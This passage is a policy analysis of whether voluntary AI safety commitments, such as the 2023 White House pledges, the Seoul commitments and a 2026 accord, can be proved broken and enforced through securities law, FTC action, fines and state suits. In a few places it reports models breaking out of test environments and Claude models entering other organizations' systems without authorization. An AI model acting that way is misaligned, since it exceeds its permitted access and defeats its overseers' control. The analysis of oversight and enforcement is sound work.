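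Trump then acted alone, signing an executive order against state AI laws on 11 December 2025 and directing the Justice Department to set up a team to challenge them in court. The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) reports that the order worried officials in California, which had passed more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state. But a president can't repeal a state law, as Techdirt's *Trump Pretends To Block State AI Laws; Media Pretends That’s Legal* (2025) pointed out the next day, and SB 53 took effect three weeks later.

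The more recent federal proposals combine preemption with some regulation. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes the draft as wide-ranging and its provisions on frontier models as the most important for many developers. The draft would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and one safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

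DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concludes that the preemption clause could apply to California's and New York's laws on frontier developers, and to a third that Illinois's legislature had just passed. The draft would also establish the federal government's AI testing center, CAISI, in law. The center now depends on the Commerce Department, which could reorganize or close it.

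In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act with two more members from each party. Its full name includes "Independent Evaluation, and Reporting", which is roughly what the accord calls for companies to arrange themselves. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as pending in committee.

Senate negotiators went further in September with a draft bill that would give AI companies a duty of care, a general legal duty to take reasonable precautions against harm. The draft would also let the federal government block unsafe models, and it would override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Under a duty of care, a company couldn't escape liability by promising nothing, so the draft addresses the critics' complaint about the accord more directly than SB 53 does.

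*AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing congressional leaders at the same time for a vote on their own AI bill. No law resulted that month. By the time of the signing, House Speaker Mike Johnson was telling reporters that technological change had "rendered obsolete" the proposals in an earlier House report on AI, and that consensus was "elusive". A week later Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published principles that would give the federal government a role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

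The November elections improved the chances of a federal law. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, and four days after the vote, *New Democratic Congressional Majority Preparing Barrage of AI Legislation* (Wilkins, 2026) described plans for many AI bills. Broadband Breakfast's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026) carries an Associated Press story from 4 December in which the party argues that action is needed because AI is developing so quickly.

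Democrats haven't settled on one plan, though. In a letter dated 19 November, Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado asked the candidates for majority leader to have a plan for regulation ready on the first day (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). He wants support for third-party evaluation, clear rules to hold AI companies accountable, and perhaps a special Senate committee on AI. He also suggests considering a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable versions of themselves.

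Democrats could hold up to 56 Senate seats by Hickenlooper's count. Even if they all agreed, they would need four Republicans to get most bills past a filibuster, and 11 Republicans plus two-thirds of the House to override a veto. Trump opposes federal AI legislation, so he might sign a bill only if it gave him something he wants, such as blocking state AI laws, which he has wanted to do for at least a year. A compromise that preempted SB 53 and the RAISE Act but only required companies to report would be the first federal frontier AI law, but it would leave fewer penalties for breaking a safety framework than there are now.

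## Whether a broken promise can be proved

To enforce a company's commitment, a government needs a promise definite enough to break and evidence that the company broke it. This is true whether a state is making companies follow their own safety frameworks, an agency wants to end a contract, or the FTC wants to sue. In most civil cases, the government only has to show that a violation is more likely than not. But some AI commitments are worded so loosely that it is hard to imagine what evidence would show a violation.

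### Seven clauses compared

A commitment is easiest to enforce if it specifies an action, a date and how much is enough, and if outsiders can check whether the company has complied. The table shows how seven clauses rate on these four points.

| Clause | Named act? | Date? | Measure? | Can an outsider check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023: publish a report on each significant new model | Yes | No | Partly; the text lists topics but not how much detail | Yes |
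| 2023: red-team models, internally and externally | Yes | No | No | Rarely |
| Seoul: publish a safety framework by the Paris summit | Yes | Yes | Partly; the text lists what to cover | Yes |
| Seoul: don't develop or deploy a model whose risks can't be kept below the thresholds | Yes | None needed | Only the company's own thresholds | Rarely |
| 2026: hire an external auditor by 31 December | Yes | Yes | Partly; any hiring counts, whatever the scope | Only if the company or auditor discloses it |
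| 2026: "robust internal controls" | Partly | Only for minimum standards, due 31 January | No | No |
| 2026: "aim to" have a board committee meet by 31 January | Only an attempt | Yes | No | Only if the company discloses it |

A breach of the auditor clause would be fairly easy to prove, because on 1 January a company either has a signed contract with an auditor or it doesn't. It would be harder to prove that a company lacked "robust internal controls". An investigator would need experts to explain what robust means, and the company would hire experts of its own. Even a hacking incident might not be enough proof, since the company could say that its controls were robust and the model was unusually good at getting around them. A breach of a promise to "aim to" hold a meeting would be harder still to prove, because a company can postpone the meeting without breaking the promise.

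The wording of the 2026 accord shifted between September and December. In the signed text, quoted by Free Press Journal, each company promises to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". In the White House's December statement, according to The Jerusalem Post, the companies agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety", without the word "independent". The accord covers models that access systems in "unintended" ways, but the December statement refers to "unexpected" ways. If engineers know from earlier tests that a model tends to break out, they can expect another escape without intending it, so the December wording might not cover it.

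A court would probably read the two texts together, because the December meeting was about carrying out the accord. But the companies signed only the accord. The White House published the second text on X, so a company that missed a deadline could say it never agreed to those exact words. The 2023 commitments don't raise this problem for OpenAI, which posted the full text on its own website in *Moving AI governance forward*.

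The formal text of the White House's 2023 AI commitments is looser about when companies must test their systems than the announcement was. The announcement, as quoted by CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, had companies committing to security testing of their systems "before their release". The red-teaming commitment in the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists areas to test, including misuse and national security, but sets no deadline. A company that tested a model a week after launch would break the promise as announced but might keep it as written. For the companies that joined in September 2023, the White House text adds that red-teaming should be consistent with privacy laws, regulations and "contractual obligations", which gives those companies another possible excuse.

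A company may need to do little to comply with a voluntary commitment. The companies that signed the White House commitments promised to reward people who report flaws. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published one year after the first signing, found that Google, Microsoft and Meta ran such programs but excluded jailbreaks, and that OpenAI's program excluded problems with its models altogether. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracks the labs, told Transformer that even a program with many exclusions "arguably complies".

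The same review found a clearer failure. Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, although the 2023 text specifically mentions this test. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking ability, which could be a precursor to self-replication. Because the commitment named a particular test, critics could at least ask about it, and Meta had to explain why it ran a different one. Nobody could challenge OpenAI in the same way for reportedly rushing the safety testing of its GPT-4o model through in a week, because the commitments set no minimum time.

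In another clause of this kind, the companies agreed to meet regularly to establish safety standards and best practices (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). They could keep this promise by meeting once a year.

### Early access for Britain's AI Safety Institute

In June 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had committed to give Britain "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes. At the Bletchley Park summit that November, governments and leading developers backed a plan to test new models together before and after release. Britain's new AI Safety Institute was to carry out Britain's part of the testing.

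Politico reported in April 2024 that Google DeepMind had given the institute some access before release, but that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, told Politico that testing before deployment was a nice idea but very difficult to implement. Companies were also reportedly wary of setting a precedent that they would submit each model to every country that asked.

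Critics could show that the institute lacked access, but proving that anyone had broken a promise was much harder. A company could meet the "early or priority" wording by letting the institute in on launch day, ahead of other researchers. The wording also came from Sunak. He didn't name Meta in June, and none of the three companies he did name had publicly promised to hand over a particular model by a particular date.

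Britain's access to unreleased models improved even though it imposed no penalty. Anthropic gave Britain's AI Safety Institute Claude 3.5 Sonnet before releasing it in June 2024, and the British and American institutes tested OpenAI's o1 before its full release that December.

### OpenAI's 20 percent

OpenAI's promise about computing power looked much more definite, because it gave a number and a period in the company's own words. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It said on its website that it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem.

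Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after creating it. Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received anything close to 20 percent and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests.

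Five US senators asked OpenAI in July 2024 whether it would honor the commitment. OpenAI answered that it had always meant the 20 percent to cover safety work across the company, not just one team. There is some reason to doubt this, since OpenAI had announced the team and the computing power together, but the answer isn't absurd, because the original sentence named a problem rather than a team. It still stretches the promise, because "safety work" could include work unrelated to superintelligence, such as filtering abusive content.

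The number is also of limited help. "Secured to date" fixes the total as of July 2023, so if OpenAI's computing power has since grown tenfold, the pledge amounts to only 2 percent of what it has now. OpenAI also didn't say how it would spread the amount over the four years, so it could have meant a quarter each year or very little until the end. The period runs until July 2027, so strictly speaking OpenAI can still keep its promise.

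After that date, an investigator could in principle prove a breach by comparing how much computing power OpenAI had secured in July 2023 with how much it later used on the problem. The investigator would also need to know which projects OpenAI counted. Only OpenAI has those records. The senators received no answer they could check, and no agency pursued the matter.

### xAI's draft framework

By signing the Seoul commitments, xAI promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025. That day it published an eight-page document marked as a draft. The draft applied to unspecified future models and said little about how xAI would choose and carry out its safeguards, which the Seoul text required a framework to explain. The company said it planned to publish an updated version within three months.

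xAI missed its 10 May deadline to publish its finished framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, publicized the missed deadline, but xAI gave no public explanation. The company released its Grok 4 model in July and published the framework on 20 August, 102 days late.

This is the easiest of the four cases to prove. Anyone could look at xAI's website on 11 May and see that the new version wasn't there. But the missed date came from xAI's own draft, not the Seoul text, and xAI had said only that it "planned" to meet it. Whether xAI also broke the Seoul commitment depends on whether an incomplete draft counts as a framework. The signatories never agreed on who would decide that, and no government tried to. xAI was able to sign the 2026 accord a year later.

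### Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card. In 2023 it had promised the White House that it would publish a report on every significant new public release, and in Seoul it had promised to be open about how it assesses risks and how outsiders are involved in that work.

Google first said that the release was "experimental" and that it would publish documentation when the model became generally available. It published a six-page model card on 16 April, 22 days after the release, and a longer report later. Critics complained that the card had very little about dangerous capabilities.

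In August 2025, 60 British legislators signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments. In the letter, organized by the campaign group PauseAI, they asked the company to set firm dates for publishing safety evaluations. Google replied that it was meeting its public commitments, including those from Seoul, and that Gemini 2.5 had gone through rigorous safety checks, some of them by outside testers.

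The legislators had a good point about the purpose of the promise, since a safety report is most useful before people start relying on a model, and members of the public were already using this one. The 2023 promise covers "public releases", and it seems a stretch to say that a model anyone can try isn't public because the developer calls it experimental. But neither text required Google to publish on launch day. Google would obviously have broken the promise if it had never published a report, but a delay of 22 days is much harder to call a breach when the promise has no date.

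The letter came from individual legislators and had no legal force. No government fined, sued or stopped buying from a company in any of the four cases. This doesn't necessarily mean officials ignored proven breaches, since only xAI clearly missed a date, and it had made that promise to the public, not to a government.

### Evidence from inside the company

Outsiders could see that xAI's framework and Google's model card were missing, but in the dispute over computing power they had to rely on people who had worked at OpenAI. With most AI commitments, the public can check whether a company has published what it promised, but evidence that it has tested or protected something as promised is usually only in the company's files. Grant Fergusson of EPIC, a digital rights group, complained to Transformer that the public knows neither the results of companies' red-teaming nor exactly what they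 test for.

Leaks can provide the missing evidence. According to Duball, The New York Times reported on the day of the White House signing, citing internal emails, that OpenAI staff had raised concerns about the security of its models months before the attack on Hugging Face. But a government can't rely on leaks, and in court a newspaper's account of an email isn't a substitute for the email itself.

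A public agency has a big advantage in proving a broken promise because it can demand documents before it sues. The FTC can issue civil investigative demands, and California's attorney general and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the sale of shares, can issue subpoenas. Private investors generally can't demand documents before suing. Under a 1995 federal law, an investor who sues for securities fraud must set out facts that strongly suggest the company knew or recklessly ignored the truth, and normally gets no documents from the company until a judge finds those facts sufficient.

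### Factual claims and aspirations

Even with good evidence of what a company did, a plaintiff still has to show that the company's words were capable of being false. American judges have often considered this question in shareholder suits. Shareholders often argue that a company lied when it praised its own ethics, and they usually lose.

In 2010 Hewlett-Packard's chief executive, Mark Hurd, resigned after an internal investigation found that he had broken the company's code of conduct, partly by submitting inaccurate expense reports to conceal a relationship with a contractor. The share price fell, and a union retirement fund sued, arguing that the company had misled investors by promoting its high ethical standards while Hurd was ignoring them. The federal appeals court in San Francisco rejected the claim in 2017. It called a code of ethics "inherently aspirational" because it describes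 how people should behave without claiming that everyone does. The judges added that securities rules effectively push companies to publish such codes. If each code were a guarantee, almost any misconduct by an executive would become securities fraud.

*Singh v. Cigna* (2019) went further because it involved statements about legal compliance, some of them in annual reports. Cigna, a health insurer, had said it had policies and procedures for complying with Medicare rules and expected to keep spending significant resources on compliance. In 2016 Medicare officials found widespread violations and barred it from enrolling new customers in some plans. Shareholders sued, but the federal appeals court in New York upheld the dismissal of their suit. It called the statements in Cigna's ethics code "a textbook example of puffery" and found those in the annual reports too tentative and generic for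 an investor to rely on.

A promise of "robust internal controls" would probably fail in the same way. A statement that a company takes AI safety seriously and devotes substantial resources to it might fail too, even if the company's safety team is begging for computing power.

The same New York court had reached a different result in 2014 in a case against JinkoSolar, a Chinese maker of solar panels. JinkoSolar's prospectus for its American share offering described its pollution-control equipment and said that environmental teams were on duty 24 hours a day at its factories. Investors alleged that the equipment was already failing to prevent serious pollution. The court let them sue because, although JinkoSolar hadn't guaranteed perfect compliance, its detailed description reassured investors about how its factories worked and left out facts that would have worried them.

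An AI developer that says engineers watch its experimental models around the clock is in a similar position to JinkoSolar. One that says it is "committed to responsible development" is closer to Cigna. The important difference is how much the company has told people about its actual practice, since both statements can be about the same subject.

*Kasky v. Nike* supports the same conclusion under California's consumer law. The court let the suit go ahead over checkable claims, such as that workers in Nike's suppliers' factories earned on average double the local minimum wage and got free meals. The evidence also included a confidential Ernst & Young report on a factory in Vietnam that the firm had inspected for Nike. The report, which activists obtained in 1997, described workers breathing chemical fumes at levels well above the legal limit. An AI auditor's report could become evidence in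 a similar way.

Calling something an opinion doesn't always protect a company. In *Omnicare* (2015), a case about a pharmacy company's share offering, the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion can mislead investors if the company leaves out important facts about the basis for that opinion. If a developer writes "we believe our controls are robust" without mentioning that its own auditor has just concluded the opposite, the statement may mislead investors even if the developer sincerely believes it.

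These rulings mostly come from securities law, where judges expect investors to discount corporate self-praise. A judge might be somewhat more generous to consumers, but the FTC also doesn't count puffery as deception, so a vague promise will be a weak basis for a securities or consumer case.

### When an AI company sells shares

Securities law could help enforce a safety commitment because it gives people outside the government a reason to look for false statements. It applies even to private companies when they sell shares, so it covered OpenAI and Anthropic when they raised money from private investors. It applies to Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Nvidia, which are publicly traded, every time they report to shareholders.

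The main antifraud rule, Rule 10b-5, forbids materially false or misleading statements in connection with buying or selling securities. A statement is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The SEC must prove that the company acted knowingly or recklessly. A private investor must also prove that they relied on the deception and that it caused them a financial loss. For false statements made in selling shares, the SEC can use another provision, under which carelessness can be enough.

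A public offering carries more risk. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act, people who buy the shares can sue over a material falsehood in the registration statement, the document that contains the prospectus, without proving the company meant to mislead them. Suppose a developer sells 50 million shares at $100 and its registration statement describes an external audit that never happened. If the price falls to $96 when the truth comes out and stays there, buyers who still hold all the shares could claim $200 million. The company would then have to prove something else caused the fall.

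Promises about the future are also riskier in an initial public offering. The 1995 law protects many companies' forecasts and plans if they come with adequate warnings, but it excludes initial public offerings. Courts apply a similar doctrine to these offerings, so a plan with adequate warnings is still fairly safe.

Several SEC cases over false claims about AI suggest which statements are easy to disprove. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay a combined $400,000. Delphia had told clients that it used their data in its machine-learning models when it didn't. In January 2025 the SEC settled with Presto Automation, a listed company whose AI took orders at drive-through restaurants. Presto had said that its product removed the need for human order-takers, but people in other countries were helping with most of the orders. Three months later the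 SEC and federal prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a privately held shopping-app company, who had raised more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases. According to the government, contractors in the Philippines and elsewhere completed them by hand.

All of these companies allegedly misdescribed what their technology was doing at the time. None of the cases concerned a promise to test a model or limit its risks. The SEC could use its existing legal theory to sue a developer that falsely told investors it had an auditor, but it would need a new theory to sue a developer for merely failing to hire an auditor.

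Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus, which became public in September 2026, that autonomous capabilities "could increase the potential for harm" and that errors, misalignment or security exploits could have real-world consequences, according to Duball, citing Reuters. Such warnings protect a company because investors can't easily claim they weren't told about a danger that the prospectus describes.

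Risk warnings can also mislead investors if what they warn of has already happened. In 2018 Google found a flaw that had exposed private data from its Google+ social network, but Alphabet's next two quarterly reports told investors that its risks hadn't materially changed. In 2021 the federal appeals court in San Francisco allowed shareholders to sue, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million. Anthropic is in a better position than Alphabet was because it has reported four cases of Claude models getting into other organizations' systems without authorization, as Mascellino notes, so the public knew the risk was real. A developer that hid such incidents and warned only of what "could" happen would be in a much worse position.

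However, securities law doesn't reach a company that says nothing. The Supreme Court held unanimously in *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024) that pure silence doesn't violate the part of Rule 10b-5 on misleading statements. The company must have said something that the missing fact makes misleading. Section 11 is a little broader because it also covers facts that the rules require a company to include, but no SEC rule specifically requires a developer to tell investors whether it has hired the auditor it promised to the President.

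A broken promise may also not be material to investors. They would care if a model hacked a customer, but they may not care that an audit firm started work three weeks late. If the share price doesn't move when the news comes out, private investors have no loss to recover.

### Promises that could support a case

The easiest breaches to prove today are failures to publish. A company that signed in Seoul and has never published a framework has broken its word, and so has a 2023 signatory that released a major new model and never reported on it. From 1 January 2027, a breach of the auditor clause can also be proved, though an outsider may need the company's cooperation or a subpoena to find out. A breach of OpenAI's 20 percent pledge could become provable in July 2027 if someone gets the records. Even with proof, a lawsuit would need a misleading statement to customers or investors, a contract,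 or a statute like SB 53.

Better drafting could make several of the other promises provable, as these examples suggest.

| Promise now | A version that outsiders could check |
|---|---|
| Implement "robust internal controls" against unintended hacking | Have an outside team try to break out of the test environment every quarter, and publish the number of attempts and escapes within 30 days |
| "Aim to" have a board committee review compliance by 31 January | Hold the review by 31 January and publish its date and the members present within a week |
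| Hire an external auditor | Have an external auditor examine every control named in the accord, and publish a summary of its findings by 30 June |
| Report on each significant new model | Publish the report before anyone outside the company can use the model, except testers, even if the release is called experimental |
| Dedicate 20 percent of computing power to alignment | State the total in processor-hours, set a minimum for each year, list what counts, and have an auditor confirm the figures |

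The third line matters most for the accord because, as Stan confirms, the auditors have no deadline. The companies could refuse these terms if the task force asked for them.

Companies may agree to fewer promises if the promises are precise, and a company can meet a numerical target without achieving much, for example by hiring a weak team to attempt the escapes. The broader word "robust" at least covers dangers that nobody thought to list. A government that wants to keep that word could ask each company to publish a description of the controls it considers robust, and to update the description whenever the controls change. An investigator could then compare the company's factual claims with its records, although this wouldn't prove that the controls were good enough.

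## Whether penalties would be imposed, and would deter

A company that provably breaks a promise may still escape punishment, or may decide that the punishment is worth bearing. The economist Gary Becker described this calculation in a 1968 paper on crime. For a company that weighs costs against benefits, a penalty deters a breach if:

*size of the penalty × chance of having to pay it > gain from the breach*

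The penalty includes everything the company loses if it gets caught, such as the fine, legal bills, lost customers and the cost of obeying a court order. The chance of paying it depends on whether officials learn of the breach, bring a case and win. The gain is the money and time the company saves by breaking its promise.

Suppose a signatory of the 2026 accord would have to spend $4 million on an external audit, including staff time, and decides to skip it. There is an even chance that officials find out, and if they do, an even chance that they sue and win. With a 25 percent chance of having to pay, a $1 million fine would cost the company $250,000 on average, so skipping the audit would save it an average of $3.75 million. To deter the company at those odds, the fine would have to exceed $16 million. Better detection alone wouldn't deter it, since even a certain fine of $1 million is less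 than the cost of the audit.

Other promises cost far more to keep than an audit. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI expanded its monitoring of models after the attack, which adds about 20 percent to the computing it needs. If the monitored work costs $1 billion, monitoring it costs another $200 million. If a company that switched the monitoring off had a 25 percent chance of paying a penalty, the penalty would have to exceed $800 million to deter it. Switching the monitoring off might also give the company a month's lead over a rival, which could be worth more than the computing saved.

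This reasoning holds only if a company that keeps its promises won't be penalized. If officials might punish it anyway, deterrence depends on how much a breach raises the chance of a penalty. Suppose the company in the first example has a 25 percent chance of a penalty if it skips the audit and, because the administration dislikes it, a 15 percent chance even if it doesn't. Skipping the audit then adds only 10 percentage points to its risk, and the fine needed to deter it rises from $16 million to $40 million.

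### How the count changes the fine

The largest penalty a court could impose depends mostly on how it counts violations. Suppose a company leaves a false sentence about its audits on its website for 90 days, and a million people read it. A judge could count one violation, 90 or a million. The table shows the maximum penalty for each way of counting, and how long Anthropic took to bring in that much revenue in the third quarter of 2026, when its revenue was $17 billion.

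| Penalty | Amount | Anthropic's revenue over | If each of 90 days counts | If each of a million readers counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's unfair competition law, per violation | $2,500 | About a second | $225,000 | $2.5 billion |
| Breaking an FTC order, per violation | $53,088 | 25 seconds | $4.8 million | $53 billion |
| SB 53, per violation | $1 million | 8 minutes | $90 million | $1 trillion |
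| Facebook's payment to the FTC in 2019 | $5 billion | 27 days | Not applicable | Not applicable |

The FTC's figure comes from eCFR's *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts*. It normally rises with inflation every January, but agencies are still using the 2025 level because there was no cost-of-living adjustment for 2026 (Federal Maritime Commission notice, Federal Register, 2026). The penalty applies only to a company already under an order.

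No judge would fine a company $1 trillion, and courts might not count violations by day or by reader under SB 53 at all. Comparing penalties to days of revenue shows only their scale. Anthropic made an operating loss in the third quarter, so it did not have 27 days of revenue to spare. But a single violation of any of these laws would clearly cost a frontier developer almost nothing.

The $53,088 is also a maximum, according to National Law Review's *How the FTC Calculates Monetary Civil Penalties for Rule Violations* (2026), and judges can set penalties far below it. In 1981 a federal appeals court held that Reader's Digest had committed a separate violation with each of nearly 18 million letters it mailed in breach of an FTC order. At the maximum of $10,000 a letter, the company could have owed about $179 billion. The appeals court upheld the trial judge's penalty of $1.75 million, or about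 ten cents a letter.

California's courts have counted violations in different ways. A judge who found that the online retailer Overstock had misled shoppers about its discounts counted days and imposed a $6.8 million penalty. In a case about Johnson & Johnson's pelvic implants, the courts counted items such as misleading brochures and instruction leaflets. The penalty after appeal was $302 million, or $1,250 for each of about 240,000 violations. If California wins its suit against OpenAI, which has a very large number of users in the state, how the court counts violations could matter more than anything else in the judgment.

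Facebook's $5 billion settlement shows how much the FTC can get from a company already under an order. The agency accused Facebook of breaking a 2012 privacy order, partly by misleading users about their control over their data. The payment was about a month of Facebook's revenue, whereas the $22.5 million Google paid in 2012 was about four hours of Google's. Two of the five commissioners still voted against the Facebook settlement as too weak. Facebook's shares rose almost 2 percent on the day the press reported the amount, but investors already expected a fine of up to $5 billion, so the rise doesn't show that the fine was painless. In 2023 the FTC accused the company, by then called Meta, of violating the new order too, which Meta disputed.

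A fine based on revenue avoids most of the argument about how to count violations. The EU's maximum of 3 percent of annual revenue would be about $2 billion for a company that earned $17 billion every quarter.

### Orders that stop or change a product

A court order can burden a company more than a fine does. The 2019 settlement also required Facebook to set up an independent privacy committee on its board, hire an outside assessor and have Mark Zuckerberg certify compliance every quarter. The 2026 accord has a quite similar design, but under the settlement Facebook could face new penalties for disobeying, and Zuckerberg could face them personally for a false certification. An executive may ignore a fine that shareholders pay, but is less likely to sign a false statement that could lead to personal penalties.

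The FTC has also made companies delete AI models. In 2021 it accused Everalbum, a photo storage app, of misleading users about facial recognition and of keeping the photos of people who had closed their accounts. Everalbum had to delete the photos and any models it had built with them. In 2023 the FTC barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition surveillance for five years, after the chain's system wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters.

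A frontier model may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, so the threat of deleting it would easily satisfy the deterrence rule. But the FTC orders deletion because a company shouldn't keep what it made from data it got by deception. A developer that skips an audit hasn't built its model from such data, so a judge would probably find deletion disproportionate.

An order not to release new models until an auditor is in place would fit the breach better. Suppose a company has revenue of $17 billion a quarter and a new model would add 5 percent. Each week of delay would then cost the company about $65 million, or 65 times the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53. The company could also end the delay by hiring the auditor.

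The federal government has already halted a frontier model, though not for breaking a voluntary commitment. In June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals. In practice, Anthropic had to suspend access for everyone. Wilf-Townsend (2026), in *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation*, criticizes the order for coming without published standards. Anthropic says the order also didn't give details of the security concern. Such an order is severe enough to deter a company, but a company can't act to avoid a penalty if it doesn't know what would trigger one.

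### Whether federal officials would act

The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic and the FTC's subpoenas are further evidence that the Trump administration will use its powers against AI companies. But none of these actions responded to a broken commitment to the government, and there is much less evidence about how the administration would respond to one.

The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has become more willing to act, as Zweifel-Keegan describes in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*. Ferguson used to argue that the country should give the AI industry "the space to realize its full potential", and was skeptical of applying consumer law before anyone could show harm. After the attack on Hugging Face, he rejected the idea that a company can blame its agents, comparing them to a tool that follows instructions. But he has been firmest about incidents that have already happened.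 A missing auditor is a failure of prevention, the kind of case Ferguson has been most reluctant to bring.

The Rytr decision is the clearest evidence of the FTC's restraint. On 22 December 2025, less than 15 months after suing the company over its AI writing tool, the FTC voted 2–0 to cancel the order Rytr had accepted. The first of its two reasons was that the alleged facts did not violate Section 5. That reason wouldn't protect a developer that lied about its audits.

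The second reason, that the order "unduly burdens" AI innovation, could matter more for safety commitments, because a requirement to hire outside assessors also burdens a developer. The White House had told the FTC in its AI Action Plan to review all its final orders for such burdens, and the Rytr decision was the first to result, according to Inside Privacy. A company may take a 20-year order less seriously if it expects a friendlier administration to cancel it.

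The President also has more control over the agency than he did a year ago. In March 2025 Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because keeping them was "inconsistent with" his administration's priorities. The FTC Act allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, so they sued. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that this restriction is unconstitutional.

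The majority reasoned that the FTC exercises executive power when it decides cases, issues rules and sues, so the President must be able to remove its commissioners. The ruling overturned a 1935 precedent. It left the FTC with two Republican commissioners and no Democrats, as the law firm Wiley notes in *U.S. Supreme Court Allows President to Remove FTC Commissioners* (2026).

Opinions differ on how much this changes. The law firm Weil points out that the White House already had significant influence over the FTC's enforcement, and thinks the old protection may mainly have given commissioners from the other party a voice. William Kovacic, a Republican who chaired the FTC in 2008 and 2009, takes the loss more seriously. He writes in *Trump v. Slaughter and the Foreseeability of Disruptive Policy Events* (2026) that the mere possibility of presidential interference raises doubts about the FTC's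 role as a judge in its own cases.

The White House appears to influence the FTC's AI policy. When the FTC proposed its statement on AI accuracy in July, Ferguson said that public comments would help the agency advance Trump's goal of American "global dominance" in AI. *The Federal Trade Commission After Trump v. Slaughter* (Branch, 2026) finds that the statement closely tracks the administration's wider AI agenda.

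Presidential control doesn't necessarily make enforcement less likely. A president who wanted the accord enforced could now insist on it, and one elected in 2028 could replace the commissioners immediately. *FTC's Changing Model Raises Questions About Its Mission*, published by Law360, reports that attorneys at Wiley expect enforcement to change more with each administration. A breach in 2027 might therefore lead to a case in 2029, if the FTC still has time to bring one.

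Favoritism would do more damage to deterrence. Wilf-Townsend worries that a few frontier developers could become "national champions", which would give officials strong reasons to play favorites and trade lenient regulation for favors. He notes that the executive branch has been harder on Anthropic, but could later do Anthropic or a competitor an unusual favor. Good relations with the White House may then protect a developer more than hiring an auditor would. In the example above, favoritism narrowed the gap between the two chances to 10 percentage points.

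Ferguson's second job, as a vice chair of the accord's task force, adds to the problem. Stan reports that he attended the December meeting about the deadlines. If the FTC sued a signatory for missing a deadline, Ferguson would be publicly admitting that the accord he helps run had failed. The company could also argue that the task force had tolerated the delay, especially if officials had quietly agreed to a later date.

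The government depends on these companies too. The Pentagon's 180-day deadline for removing Anthropic's products suggests that AI suppliers are hard to replace. Officials also want American developers to stay ahead of China's. This dependence is a stronger argument against debarment or a halt on releases than against fines, because the government can fine a supplier and keep using its products. But fines are the penalties that a frontier developer can most easily afford, which weakens their deterrent effect.

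### Whether the states fill the gap

The President can't fire a state attorney general. Voters elect the attorney general in 43 states, and suing a large technology company can be popular with them. At least nine states have already sued OpenAI. State consumer laws often allow penalties for a first violation.

Republican states have brought some of the biggest technology cases. In 2024 Meta agreed to pay Texas $1.4 billion over allegations that it collected data on people's faces without their consent. The Texas biometric law allows penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, and Facebook had millions of users in the state. In California, county district attorneys and the attorneys of the largest cities can also sue under the unfair competition law, so a company can't rely on good relations with one official.

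State laws are beginning to cover audits too. Wilf-Townsend notes that in July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require frontier developers to have their safety practices independently audited every year. A signatory covered by that law would have a legal reason to hire an auditor, whatever happened to the accord. Connecticut has created a pilot program for state-approved organizations that assess AI systems.

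The FTC may try to limit what states can do. In its statement on AI accuracy, it asserts that Section 5 could override some state AI laws, though it acknowledges that the FTC Act doesn't expressly provide for this, as Branch points out. According to Arnold & Porter (2026), the executive order behind the statement targeted laws that change what models tell users and gave Colorado's AI law as an example. EPIC (2026), the digital rights group, argues that the FTC has no such authority. Even if the FTC is right, a state law against lying about audits doesn't require anyone to change a model's outputs. An act of Congress would threaten state laws much more than the FTC's statement does.

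A small state would struggle to investigate a frontier developer alone and may have to wait for others to join, though California has a large legal staff. A state also can't easily compel a federal task force to reveal what a company told it. California has a conflict of interest because it collects taxes from OpenAI, Anthropic and their employees, but Bonta sued anyway. Despite these limits, states seem to make up for much of the federal restraint when a company has misled the public. They do less when a company silently breaks a promise, unless a state statute requires what it promised.

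### How companies have revised their safety frameworks

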